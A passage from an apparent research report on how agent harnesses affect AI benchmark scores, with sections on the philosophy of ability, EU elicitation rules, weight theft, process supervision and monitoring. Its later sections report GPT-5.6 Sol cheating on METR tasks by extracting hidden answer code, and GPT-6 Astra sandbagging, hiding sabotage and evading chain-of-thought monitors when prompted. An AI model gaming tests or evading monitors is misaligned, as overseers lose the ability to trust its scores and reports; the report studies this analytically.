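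That doesn't mean the harness affects accuracy more than the model does. The equation holds price constant, so a harness that gets the same answers for a tenth of the money counts as a large improvement. In the extreme cases Gundlach and colleagues found, changing the harness cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 100. Their result fits quite well with the coding studies, in which harnesses changed cost more than scores. The data also have a weakness that regression can't fully correct. Most harnesses on the leaderboard were made for a single benchmark, so the usual comparison is between a specialized harness and the same general-purpose one.

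### Why the gaps differ

How much a harness affects results depends partly on where the task's state is stored. On ARC-AGI-3, the rules a model works out exist only in its reasoning and notes, so a harness that deletes the reasoning deletes most of what the model has learned. In a software repository, the edited files remain on disk, and the agent can rerun the tests to check its progress. An agent that forgets its earlier work there needs extra steps to recover, which would explain why so many harness differences in coding show up in the token count.

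Even in coding, the loss becomes serious when the window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) kept the model, tools and tasks fixed and changed how the harness handled a history too long for a window of about 20,000 tokens. The new version shortened old tool results and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With it, the agent completely fixed 72 of 169 bugs, up from 43. It also helped three other models without adjustment. A better summary of old material is unlikely to help as much when an agent never fills its window.

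Time limits have a similar effect. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared native and neutral harnesses on 80 private programming tasks. The time limit cut off 81 runs, and in 22 of them the agent had already produced a working repair. A slower harness can therefore lose points for tasks that its model has solved. Opus 4.6 lost a CORE-Bench task this way in Claude Code, after computing the right answer. Terminal-Bench also records timeouts. On its public leaderboard, GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Those entries weren't a controlled experiment, so the settings may have differed as well. *How good is your harness?*, another analysis of Terminal-Bench, estimates that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model.

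An average can also hide opposite effects on different tasks. Overall, Arjmandi found almost no advantage for the native harness, with differences of −1.25 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and +1.25 for GPT-5.5, both well within the margin of error. But in its native harness, Opus 4.8 scored 9 points lower on 61 repository tasks and almost 24 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results and calls for a new experiment to confirm the pattern.

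Training in a native harness is probably not the main cause of these gaps, because native harnesses don't win consistently. On the general tasks in Harness-Bench, Codex ranked fifth or sixth of seven for all three GPT-5.6 models, although it did better on a small set of tasks involving images. In Ramp's results, two OpenAI models did better in their native harness, but Opus 5.5 did not. Familiarity with the interface probably matters most when the generic harness lacks something the model has learned to depend on, as on ARC-AGI-3. Most coding harnesses let the model edit files, run commands and read the results, and a model trained in one of them will have practised nearly everything it needs in the others.

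Whether the gaps will close as models improve is less certain. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, which is also how micjm reads Ramp's data. But some of this is because scores near 100% leave little room for a gap. Opus 5.5, for example, solved between 93% and 95% of the easier SWE-bench tasks in Liu and Han's three harnesses.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on general research questions in three harnesses: a plain ReAct loop, one that made the model write a plan first, and one that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace predicted before collecting any data that more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness, but found otherwise. On the harder questions, changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 points, the largest gap for any model. That figure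 excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and the gap falls to 14 points if they are counted as failures.

The plain loop also had a different web tool from the other two harnesses, so the gap isn't purely an effect of planning. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs. A harness that makes a model plan before it acts helps more when the model can't plan in private reasoning first. Repeating the experiment with reasoning on would show how much of the 28-point gap the model can close by itself.

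## Whether the line between capability and scaffolding survives

In 2023 it was fairly easy to separate what a model could do from what its scaffolding did for it. Training has since moved many of the scaffolding's decisions into the weights, yet GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 still depends heavily on the harness.

People who build and test agents explain this in four ways. Training may have restored the line between the model and its scaffolding, or eroded it. The line may have moved, so that it now separates a model's skill from the access someone gives it. Or there may never have been a single line, because capability was always relative to stated conditions.

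### Testing a model in a thin loop

The line between capability and scaffolding can arguably be drawn again, because a good agent now needs little software around the model. A loop that passes on every request and returns every result makes no choices about the task, so if an agent in such a loop traces the invoice bug to `dates.py`, the credit belongs to the model. Sang and colleagues describe developers as training a model that "effectively becomes the system itself". Testing the models of 2023 in a thin loop would have understated their ability, because they needed a pipeline to do their best. Today, most models do about as well on bug-fixing tests with a bare command line as in a commercial product, so an evaluator loses little by testing them that way.

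ARC Prize also argues that its shared Standard harness makes comparisons fairer, because if every developer brought its own harness, a difference between two scores could come from the models or from the software. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system able to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It believes that such a future system should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which provides all the information needed to solve them. This is a reasonable demand, since general intelligence includes coping with an unfamiliar interface.

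### Models and harnesses trained as pairs

OpenAI draws the opposite conclusion from the same benchmark. Its models keep their earlier reasoning during both training and use, so the company recommends testing them that way. On this view, a score always measures the model together with its settings.

Gundlach and colleagues go further and conjecture that Claude and Claude Code could come to fit each other in ways that outsiders couldn't copy without training a large model on their own harness. Anthropic can train Claude by reinforcement learning inside Claude Code, adjust Claude Code to suit the new Claude, and repeat. Claude might then work less well in other harnesses, and an outside company's product could get worse when the company switches to a newer Claude.

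They say they can't tell from their data whether this is happening. The data do show that harnesses affect models differently. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, a specialised harness made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a specialised harness helped some models and hurt others. So a harness doesn't add a fixed number of points to every model's score. But a harness may happen to suit a model that was never trained in it, so these differences are only weak evidence for the conjecture.

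### Skill and access

Philosophers of ability distinguish two senses of "can." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates them with a trained tennis player. When she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball, she has the specific ability to serve, because she needs nothing more. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability.

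An agent that knows how to search the web still can't do so in a sandbox without a network. The skill is in its weights, but access depends on its harness. If the line between capability and scaffolding has moved, planning and error recovery now count as capability, while tools, credentials and permissions remain scaffolding because training can't put them in the weights.

The distinction also explains what a sandbox does to a capability. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, though it won't break when someone strikes it. Philosophers say that the packaging masks the glass's disposition to break. Blocking the network likewise masks the agent's ability to search, and the agent can search again as soon as someone unblocks it, without any training.

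A thin loop may not measure everything a model can do. In Strands' tests, Claude Opus 5 wrote useful search programs hundreds of times, but it would have had no chance to show this ability in a harness with no way to run code.

However, skill and access aren't fully independent. A player who practises her serve with one racquet may serve better with it than with others. Someone who believes that training has eroded the line between capability and scaffolding can accept the distinction between skill and access, but reply that a model's skill has adapted to the access it trained with.

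### Capability under stated conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to connect general and specific abilities. One treats general abilities as basic, so that a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. This fits the division into skill and access. The other treats specific abilities as basic, so that a general ability is just a specific ability across some range of circumstances. On that reading, there is no fact about what a model can do beyond what it does under each set of conditions.

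*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) uses a definition of the second kind for practical work, treating a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items with similar conditions. A single failure doesn't show a lack of capability, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a fuller account. They identify a language model with the bare function that takes a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. The rest counts as background conditions, including the program that cuts text into tokens, the rule for choosing the next one, and the prompt. Their definition is roughly this:

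A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across test questions, it succeeds at the task whenever its output is best explained as aimed at that task.

The last clause plays the same role as "trying" in accounts of human ability. To apply it, an evaluator changes the question. The output should change if the difference matters to φ and stay the same otherwise. Suppose someone tells a model to reply "57" to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct, but it would be the same for 24 + 34, so it isn't evidence that the model can add.

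The clause sensibly excludes a harness that supplies the answer, but the definition still admits one that supplies the method. In the rehearsal experiment by Lee and colleagues, the prompt dictated the solution. If an evaluator changed the invoice bug and left those instructions alone, a model that made the old edit would be following instructions rather than diagnosing the fault. A fixed pipeline that always opens the relevant file and asks for a correction would pass the test, because a different bug would lead to a different correction.

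Harding and Sharadin suggest treating especially complex scaffolding as a change to the model's architecture, which creates a new model. This gives them a way to deal with the pipeline, but they don't say how complex the scaffolding has to be, so it's still unclear where to draw the line.

Their account is also less relativist than it looks. Because the definition requires only *some* set of conditions, one favourable harness is enough to show a general ability. What a model can do in a particular product, where the conditions are fixed, is a separate question. Gundlach and colleagues similarly advise leaderboard designers to run several harnesses and take the best score to find a system's maximum capability, but to use the customers' own harness to find out what customers will get.

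The encyclopedia also distinguishes local abilities from more global ones, which helps to describe absorption. A player who can serve only on a good court with little wind has a local ability, while one who can serve almost anywhere has a more global one. Similarly, an older model that fixed bugs reliably only in a well-made pipeline had a local ability, while a trained model that fixes them in many harnesses has a more global one. Both can fix bugs by Harding and Sharadin's definition, but the trained model depends less on the setup around it. Where training mainly improves reliability, this description is better than saying that training creates an ability from nothing.

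### Otto's notebook and the agent's notes

If something outside the weights can be part of an agent's mind, a test that removes it may remove part of the agent. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that a person's mind can include things outside the body. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there, while Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

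An agent's notes file can play a similar role. If the bug-fixing agent records that the fault is in `dates.py`, and compaction then removes everything else it knew about the fault, it can read the file and carry on. A second agent with identical weights, but a note that wrongly names `export.py`, would go there instead. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto, physically identical from the skin inwards, who walks to 51st Street because his notebook has the wrong address.

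"The Extended Mind" counts a notebook as part of a mind only under certain conditions. Otto's qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts it automatically. The paper more tentatively adds a fourth condition, that he endorsed the information when he wrote it down.

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, apply these conditions to agents. They argue that easy access depends on the speed of the memory store, while regular consultation and trust depend on how the loop uses it. If memory may take up at most a share β of the running time, the number of lookups an agent can afford per reasoning step is

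f_max = β / (1 − β) · r / c

where r is the length of a reasoning step and c is the time one lookup takes. With β at 0.1 and one-second steps, an agent can afford about 950 lookups per step from a store in its own process, if a small local model prepares the searches. When both the store and the preparation require network calls, it can afford about 0.36, which is less than one.

Fast access didn't make their agents use the store well. In a trip-planning test, the agents saved up to 17 items but searched the store only once per run, for at most eight of them. In the basic version of the test, every fact they failed to recall was in the store. Otto would be a poor example of an extended mind if he filled his notebook but rarely opened it. A harness can fix this by checking the store before every action, or training can teach the model to check, but only training would be absorption.

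The analogy also leaves open how much the weights contribute. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself is an extended system made up of a person and a notebook, but they don't claim that the notebook is part of his brain. Similarly, a notes file can be part of the agent without being part of the weights.

Both sides of the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 can find support in Clark and Chalmers's paper. Clark and Chalmers accept that the brain is a package of portable resources "of interest in its own right", which is a good reason to test models in a generic harness. But they argue that the test is whether an aid is reliably available, as a slide rule is for an engineer who always wears one on his belt. They also suggest that a brain can develop to rely on the aids around it as it learns, and training in a native harness may make a model rely on that harness in the same way.

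Otto differs from an agent in two ways that matter for testing. First, Otto still remembers what he did a moment ago without his notebook, whereas weights keep no memory between calls, so removing everything the harness stores would leave little of the agent to test. Second, an operator can easily copy an agent's notes to another model, edit them or delete them. Such interference is an ordinary choice of settings for an agent, unlike the theft of Otto's notebook, a risk Clark and Chalmers dismiss because a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain.

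Some philosophers reject the whole argument. Adams and Aizawa objected in 2001 that a reliable connection can show that the notebook influences Otto's thinking, but not that the notebook is part of his thinking. Khan and Lipizzi concede the point and claim only that a fast store can fill the same functional role as a context window. Evaluators don't have to settle the dispute, because on either view a score earned with a notes file measures the model and the file together.

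### A common test

Scores can help to decide between the four answers. Let S(θ, h) be the average score of weights θ in harness h on a fixed set of tasks, and split it into three parts:

S(θ, h) = m(θ) + b(h) + c(θ, h)

Here m is the model's average score over the harnesses tested, b is the amount the harness adds or subtracts for every model, and c is the remainder for that particular pair of model and harness.

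| Answer | Expected pattern | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The line is restored | b and c are close to zero among harnesses with the same affordances, and the thinnest one shows nearly everything the model can do | Large gaps between such harnesses, or large gains from adding tools |
| The line is eroded | c is clearly positive in the training harness and lower elsewhere | Models that do as well in other developers' harnesses as in their own |
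| The line has moved | Scores change a lot when affordances change and little otherwise | Large gaps when affordances stay the same |
| Capability is relative to conditions | No particular pattern | Scores that barely change under any conditions, which would make stating the conditions pointless |

The last answer is the least likely to be proved wrong, because it is compatible with almost any result. It is a good rule for reporting scores, but it doesn't predict what will happen in an untested harness.

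A high score in the training harness isn't enough to show that a model depends on it, because that harness may be the best one for every model. The test needs two models, one trained in harness A and one in harness B:

I = [S(θ_A, A) − S(θ_A, B)] − [S(θ_B, A) − S(θ_B, B)]

If A is simply the better harness, the two brackets are equal and I is zero. If each model depends on its own harness, I is positive. May and colleagues measured all four scores in their experiment with saved variables. With the loose limit on tool calls, I is (0.77 − 0.61) − (0.23 − 0.51), or 0.44 on a scale where a perfect score is 1. That is strong co-dependence, though the model was small and learned by imitation.

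For Astra on ARC-AGI-3, only the first bracket is available. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored about 36 points higher with the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness, though both allowed the same moves. This is evidence against a restored line, at least for these games. The Provider Adapter is also closer to Astra's training, so its higher score is what we would expect if the line had eroded.

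Calculating the missing bracket requires a comparable model trained without retained reasoning. If that model also gained 36 points from the Provider Adapter, *I* would be zero, and memory would help any player. If it gained nothing, *I* would be about 36, and the gap would come from Astra's training. Nobody has published that comparison. ARC Prize found that when Astra solved the same game at the same reasoning setting in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, but either explanation would account for that.

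If remembering its earlier reasoning counts as an affordance, the two harnesses gave Astra different access, and a large gap is expected. If it doesn't, the gap is a serious counterexample to the claim that the line has moved. Evaluators have to decide this before seeing the scores, because otherwise anyone could explain away any gap by finding another affordance that differed.

Bug-fixing agents avoid most of this difficulty because they can take much the same actions in nearly every harness, and their scores are usually similar too. The distinction between skill and access therefore holds up well for bug fixing.

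### Reasoning that the model writes and the harness keeps

Retained reasoning is hard to classify because the model writes it, the harness stores it between requests, and an evaluator can withhold it. Neither who wrote a text nor where it is stored is enough, in general, to decide whether it counts as the model's own work or as scaffolding.

Relying on outside storage doesn't make something scaffolding. A model relies on it even to write a sentence, because it produces one token at a time and a program adds each token to the input before requesting the next. Harding and Sharadin count that program among the background conditions, but nobody concludes that the model can't write by itself. The reasoning at the start of a long reply depends on the same kind of storage. So does reasoning from before the last tool call, which differs mainly in that a tool result has arrived since.

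Text or code isn't part of a model just because the model wrote it. Otherwise, a summary, a notes file and a library of programs that the model wrote last month would all count. ARC Prize doesn't credit the model alone with Astra's results in the PRO-LONG harness, which seems right even though Astra wrote the tools it used there.

Harding and Sharadin offer a third rule, that a feature counts as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations. Retained reasoning would then have been part of an OpenAI model while everyone tested with it, and would have stopped being part of it when ARC Prize tested without it. This would be strange if the boundary were a fact about the model, but Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary as largely a convention, to be judged by its usefulness.

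The Standard harness's choice to keep Astra's visible notes but not its private reasoning is also a convention, since the weights produced both and the harness could have stored both. The notes can be very dense, as in one game where `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` recorded a plan for moving two mechanisms in order. Their advantage is that every provider can offer them in the same form and outsiders can read them. With the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize has to rely on OpenAI for what the preserved reasoning contains.

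The two harnesses also set Astra different tasks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* argues that external memory changes the task from recalling information to recognising and using what the memory system retrieves. In the Standard harness, Astra has to condense a game into notes and rebuild its understanding from them. With the Provider Adapter, it can continue an earlier line of thought. The weights can support each skill to a different degree, and the harness determines which skill the score depends on.

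The most workable approach is therefore to list retained reasoning as a form of access, separately from tools, and to say which skill each score measures. ARC Prize has moved in this direction by deciding to report results from both harnesses, with the conditions labelled. It would still be useful to know whether the 36-point gap comes from poor note-taking, which training Astra in the Standard harness could help test. If the training closed the gap, Astra had lacked a skill it could learn. If a large gap remained after plenty of practice, the notes probably can't carry everything the reasoning does.

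## What changes for safety testing, release and oversight

Safety testers need to find out how much a model could do for its best-equipped users, so they have less room for error than someone ranking products, who can tolerate a harness that understates a model's ability by a few points. If training fits a model to its native harness, a tester who uses another one may miss abilities that customers or attackers will later find.

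### Getting the best out of a model

Evaluators use the word elicitation for the effort to bring out the best performance a model can give. In the earlier notation, where S(θ, h) is the average score of weights θ in harness h, a tester who uses only harness g falls short by

max_h S(θ, h) − S(θ, g)

where the maximum covers every harness that someone might realistically use. The tester can't calculate this without trying other harnesses. Trying several introduces a bias of its own, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If three harnesses are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of the three will be about 1.7 points too high on average. That is a small price in a safety test, when the alternative could be to miss a gap like the 36 points on ARC-AGI-3.

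METR relied partly on statements from OpenAI in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had trained to work through compaction. METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, and OpenAI replied that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. It also said that it didn't rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR says it did not verify these statements and assumed they were true.

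METR could test for itself whether its harness was holding the model back. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its usual harness and less than an hour in Codex, the model's native harness. A simple harness with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's own. The comparison is rough because the task sets weren't identical, but a tester who used only the native harness would have got a much lower estimate. Testers can therefore guard against a poor harness by trying several, including the native one.

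Missing affordances can lower a score too. METR found that some failures came from tasks that were ambiguous or assumed affordances its agent lacked. Leaving out seven problematic tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR more material: the model's raw chain of thought (the text it writes while reasoning), a "railfree" version of the model, and a guide to setting up the Codex harness for outside assessors. METR measured its published time horizons with its own ReAct harness, so they don't show what Codex would have added.

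In the event, cheating mattered far more than any plausible difference between harnesses. The model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested in that harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that specified the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on what it does with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours |
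| Discard those runs | About 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It adds that the harness's prompts and the task wording can influence how often a model cheats. The choice of harness can therefore distort tests of both what a model can do and how it tends to behave.

### Rules about the model and rules about the system

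The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", mostly the most advanced ones. Developers can meet these duties by following an optional code of practice. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods have to match what relevant misusers could achieve and how the model is expected to be used, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Developers base the expected use on the products they plan and on known uses of similar models. A developer that will sell a model inside a coding product therefore has, in effect, to test it with scaffolding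 like that product's. The duty is weaker for a harness that another company builds later, because the developer only has to consider existing integrations it knows about.

Under the code's glossary, one model may have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". Two such versions could have identical weights, so the code's term "model" already covers part of what this report calls the harness. But the code's list of risk sources separates the model from the harness. It puts long-horizon planning and the ability to use tools under capabilities, and access to tools and the level of human oversight under affordances.

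These are the main rules and what each one applies to.

| Rule | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| EU code: elicitation | The model, with scaffolding and tools that match its expected use |
| EU code: updates to the risk report | The model, its affordances and the systems that contain it |
| EU code: specific protections against theft | Unreleased weights |
| OpenAI: Critical level for cybersecurity | The model "with the right tools and access" |

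Moving scaffolding into the weights makes little difference to the elicitation rule. The test has to include planning whether it comes from a script or from the weights. The rule on updates also covers both cases, since further training and access to additional tools are both examples of changes that require a new report. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new report before offering the changed model on the market.

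The code's rules on theft, by contrast, include encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every copy, but they don't mention the harness. When a model learns planning that was previously written in a script, that planning therefore comes under the code's strictest security rules.

The threshold for systemic risk has a similar gap. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some less advanced models may also pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding".

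OpenAI sets its own thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers biological, chemical and cyber threats and AI self-improvement. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. That is sensible, given how far the HarnessX experiments raised scores without changing any weights. The same version lists long-range autonomy only as a research category, although this is the ability that training on whole tasks most directly develops. OpenAI was still working out how such an ability might cause severe harm and how to elicit it.

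In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework that relates its practices to the EU code and to California's law on frontier AI, but the company kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

It is harder to establish how fully developers follow the elicitation rule. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' published tests with the EU code's requirements, but it can only cover what the developers chose to publish.

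Time is another constraint. The EU code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took about two weeks. Two days before sending OpenAI a draft, METR learned that a bug might have affected the model and that it should ideally rerun its tests. An evaluator on a two-week schedule has little chance to learn an unfamiliar harness, let alone compare several.

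### Release and theft

A developer can publish a model and keep its planning script on private servers, but it can't hold back planning that the model has learned. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights also gets the model's ability to order its steps, recover from errors and check its work. They still need a loop and some tools, but a harness as small as mini-SWE-agent can be enough.

A copy of the model's weights doesn't include the developer's access controls. Whoever runs the copy decides which actions to allow. Training may have made the model less likely to take some actions, but the EU code lists the possible removal of such safeguards as a risk in its own right.

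Gundlach and colleagues argue that if a model and its harness fit each other closely, a thief needs both to get full performance, so the theft of one alone is less serious. A company could strengthen this protection by making its harness depend on tools available only inside legitimate organisations. But if a good harness works with any model, a leaked harness could improve many models at once. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers may need to guard harnesses as carefully as weights, and note that Anthropic accidentally leaked the software behind Claude Code in March 2026.

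Neither concern about harnesses seems very large for coding. The choice of harness rarely changes bug-fixing scores much, so a stolen model would perform almost as well without its native harness, and a leaked harness would do little to improve other models. The dependence between model and harness could matter more on tasks like the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Even there, it would offer only weak protection, because someone who has the weights can train them further. Lee and colleagues showed that a small model could learn an unfamiliar interface with practice. Someone who has only the harness still needs a capable model. The weights are therefore more valuable than the harness, and their share of the combined value grows as they absorb more of the scaffolding.

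A rival can also copy learned behaviour without stealing anything, by training another model on recorded runs. Jeremy Kahn points out in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Fortune, 2026) that concealing part of a model's reasoning makes such copying harder. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to hide the text that outside evaluators most want to read.

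### Christiano's argument for readable steps

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who co-proposed iterated amplification, argued that agents assembled from calls to a language model are safer than agents optimised end to end. Each call does a task that people can understand, and the calls exchange text that people can read. He concluded that, at any level of ability, it is safer to rely more on the assembly of calls and less on the individual model.

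His first reason was that the agent chooses each step by predicting what a person would approve of. If a plan for fixing the invoice bug included deleting the customer records, the model would probably reject that step because a person would. Nobody has to define a measurable goal, so the agent has no score to exploit. Christiano also thought that an assembly could match a given level of ability using a weaker model, and that a weaker model is less likely to deceive its developers. Finally, overseers can inspect an assembly wherever its parts connect and change the parts that go wrong.

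He also argued that if developers neglected agents in 2023, easy improvements would pile up and someone would later make them all at once, when models were more dangerous. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later on. He thought this trade might be worthwhile because he considered preparation time much more valuable once AI was powerful.

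The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a related argument at about the same time, that an agent behaves more predictably when its goals are stored as readable text. A trained agent still receives its task in words, but training can add tendencies that aren't written down. GPT-5.6 Sol had readable instructions for METR's tasks and still looked for ways to cheat.

A critic replied to Christiano that developers would train agents end to end because that was the fastest way to make them work. Splitting a task among several model calls rarely beat a good prompt in 2023, and AutoGPT didn't really work. The critic expected reinforcement learning on complicated tasks to produce agents that were hard to inspect and whose reasoning became a less faithful record of how they reached their answers.

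Christiano then clarified that he was defending better scaffolding, not end-to-end training. He guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to performance. He also predicted that trained agents would still reason in steps that looked understandable, divide tasks into understandable pieces and use tools designed for people.

Three years later, the critic has turned out to be right about the method. Training made far more than a marginal difference in the Search-R1 experiments, and the big developers now train their agents on whole tasks. But Christiano was largely right about what the agents' work would look like. The agents type ordinary commands, keep notes in text and give subagents written instructions.

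A safer design can lose to a more capable one, so the critic's success doesn't refute the safety argument. A reply in the discussion of *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues that people want a system that does their work, and that a capable model needs only a short prompt and some tools to become an agent. On this view, developers won't give up end-to-end training unless the law requires it.

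The safety argument also has weaknesses. An assembly can still optimize for a bad target if its loop keeps revising work until some score goes up, even when every step is readable. A step that looks reasonable in isolation may also be part of a harmful sequence.

### Supervising steps or results

Christiano expected untrained assemblies to fall behind eventually, so he proposed training the model to make an assembly's decisions by itself, as in iterated amplification. He wanted the training to reward the process rather than the result.

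Under outcome supervision, an action earns credit or blame for how the whole attempt turns out. Under process supervision, its reward is

r_t = O(s_t, a_t)

where O is an overseer's rating of action a_t in situation s_t. The overseer may read the model's justification or get help from other models, but the rating doesn't depend on what happens when the agent carries out the action.

If the agent proposes weakening the test that catches the bug, an outcome reward based on that test would reinforce the change. An overseer who reads the proposal can see that it doesn't fix the bug and rate it badly, so the model has no incentive to find tricks that work only when nobody checks them.

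Under process supervision, an overseer who doesn't understand why a strange-looking edit to `dates.py` is correct will rate it poorly and so discourage it, even though a test run would have shown that it works. It also needs a judgement on every step, and a long run may have hundreds. Christiano himself thought there was a good chance that it couldn't compete with outcome supervision, though he expected it to do better than pure imitation.

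Most of the training methods in this report reward outcomes. GiGPO assigns credit to individual steps, but it calculates each step's value from later rewards, so it isn't process supervision. The closest thing to a test of process supervision is Sandlund's unsuccessful attempt to train delegation with a language model as the grader. That was one small experiment with an unreliable grader, so it is weak evidence about what careful human oversight could achieve.

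METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, because penalising bad intentions in the text may teach a model to stop writing them down. In process supervision, an overseer can reduce the pressure to hide intentions by grading proposed actions and not the private reasoning. The reasoning then remains useful as evidence to the extent that it is legible.

### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

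In a fixed pipeline, the programmer's script records part of the system's logic, such as why testing followed editing. A trained agent's harness can still log every command and file change, but the reasons for them appear only in the model's reasoning, if anywhere. Training on whole tasks therefore makes overseers depend more on that reasoning.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning had become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

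OpenAI emphasises that these evasions came mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and takes this as a hint that the model may only be able to evade monitors on tasks that need little reasoning. But the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability also decreased in the company's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the decrease as "substantial".

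OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. Ignoring false alarms,

flags per task = m · d

where m is how often the model misbehaves and d is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches. Flags would halve if m halved. They would also halve if m stayed the same and d fell from 80% to 40%. So large a fall seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's monitors can read the agent's actions as well as its reasoning. But without a separate estimate of d, the flags can't show how much better Astra's behaviour is.

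METR had anticipated this problem in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had been able to detect it. METR wrote that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think a traditional test before release can rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

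### Reasoning that nobody can read

Overseers may be unable to follow an agent's reasoning because the developer withholds it or the model never wrote it down. Outsiders cannot read the reasoning that ARC Prize's Provider Adapter preserves between requests, but a developer can choose to show such text to an evaluator, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the EU code, evaluators should get chains of thought where appropriate.

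The second problem is harder to solve. Kahn explains that part of Astra's design uses recurrent depth. An ordinary model passes its input through its layers once for each token, so longer reasoning has to go through written text. With recurrent depth, a block of layers runs several times on its own output before the model writes anything. Some studies have found that this can match ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computation, but the intermediate steps are only numbers. An evaluator could ask for these numbers, but they are much harder to interpret than sentences.

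OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that the company cares deeply about monitoring reasoning. He and other OpenAI researchers said it had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes. He may be right about Astra, since a model that controls its written reasoning better would be harder to monitor in any architecture. The published results don't separate the effect of this control from the effect of the design change.

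Several critics Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard for legible reasoning. The EU code currently asks developers only to report information relevant to their safeguards, such as a less legible chain of thought. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators relied on models' written reasoning to work out what happened in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. Pachocki himself co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

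Overseers can partly compensate by watching actions more closely. OpenAI has added monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes a significant amount of computation, and says it needs auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. Access controls also work without legible reasoning.

### A level of capability or a grant of power

People who worry about dangerous AI disagree about when the danger begins. Some think it begins when a model reaches a certain level of capability, so they want developers to test models against thresholds and add safeguards once a model crosses one, even before release. Others think it begins when someone gives a model the credentials, network access or authority to do damage, so they would focus on controlling what models are given.

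A simple model shows where the two sides differ. The probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(access) · P(attempt | access) · P(success | attempt)

and the probability that a model has dangerous access is

P(access) = p + (1 − p) · e

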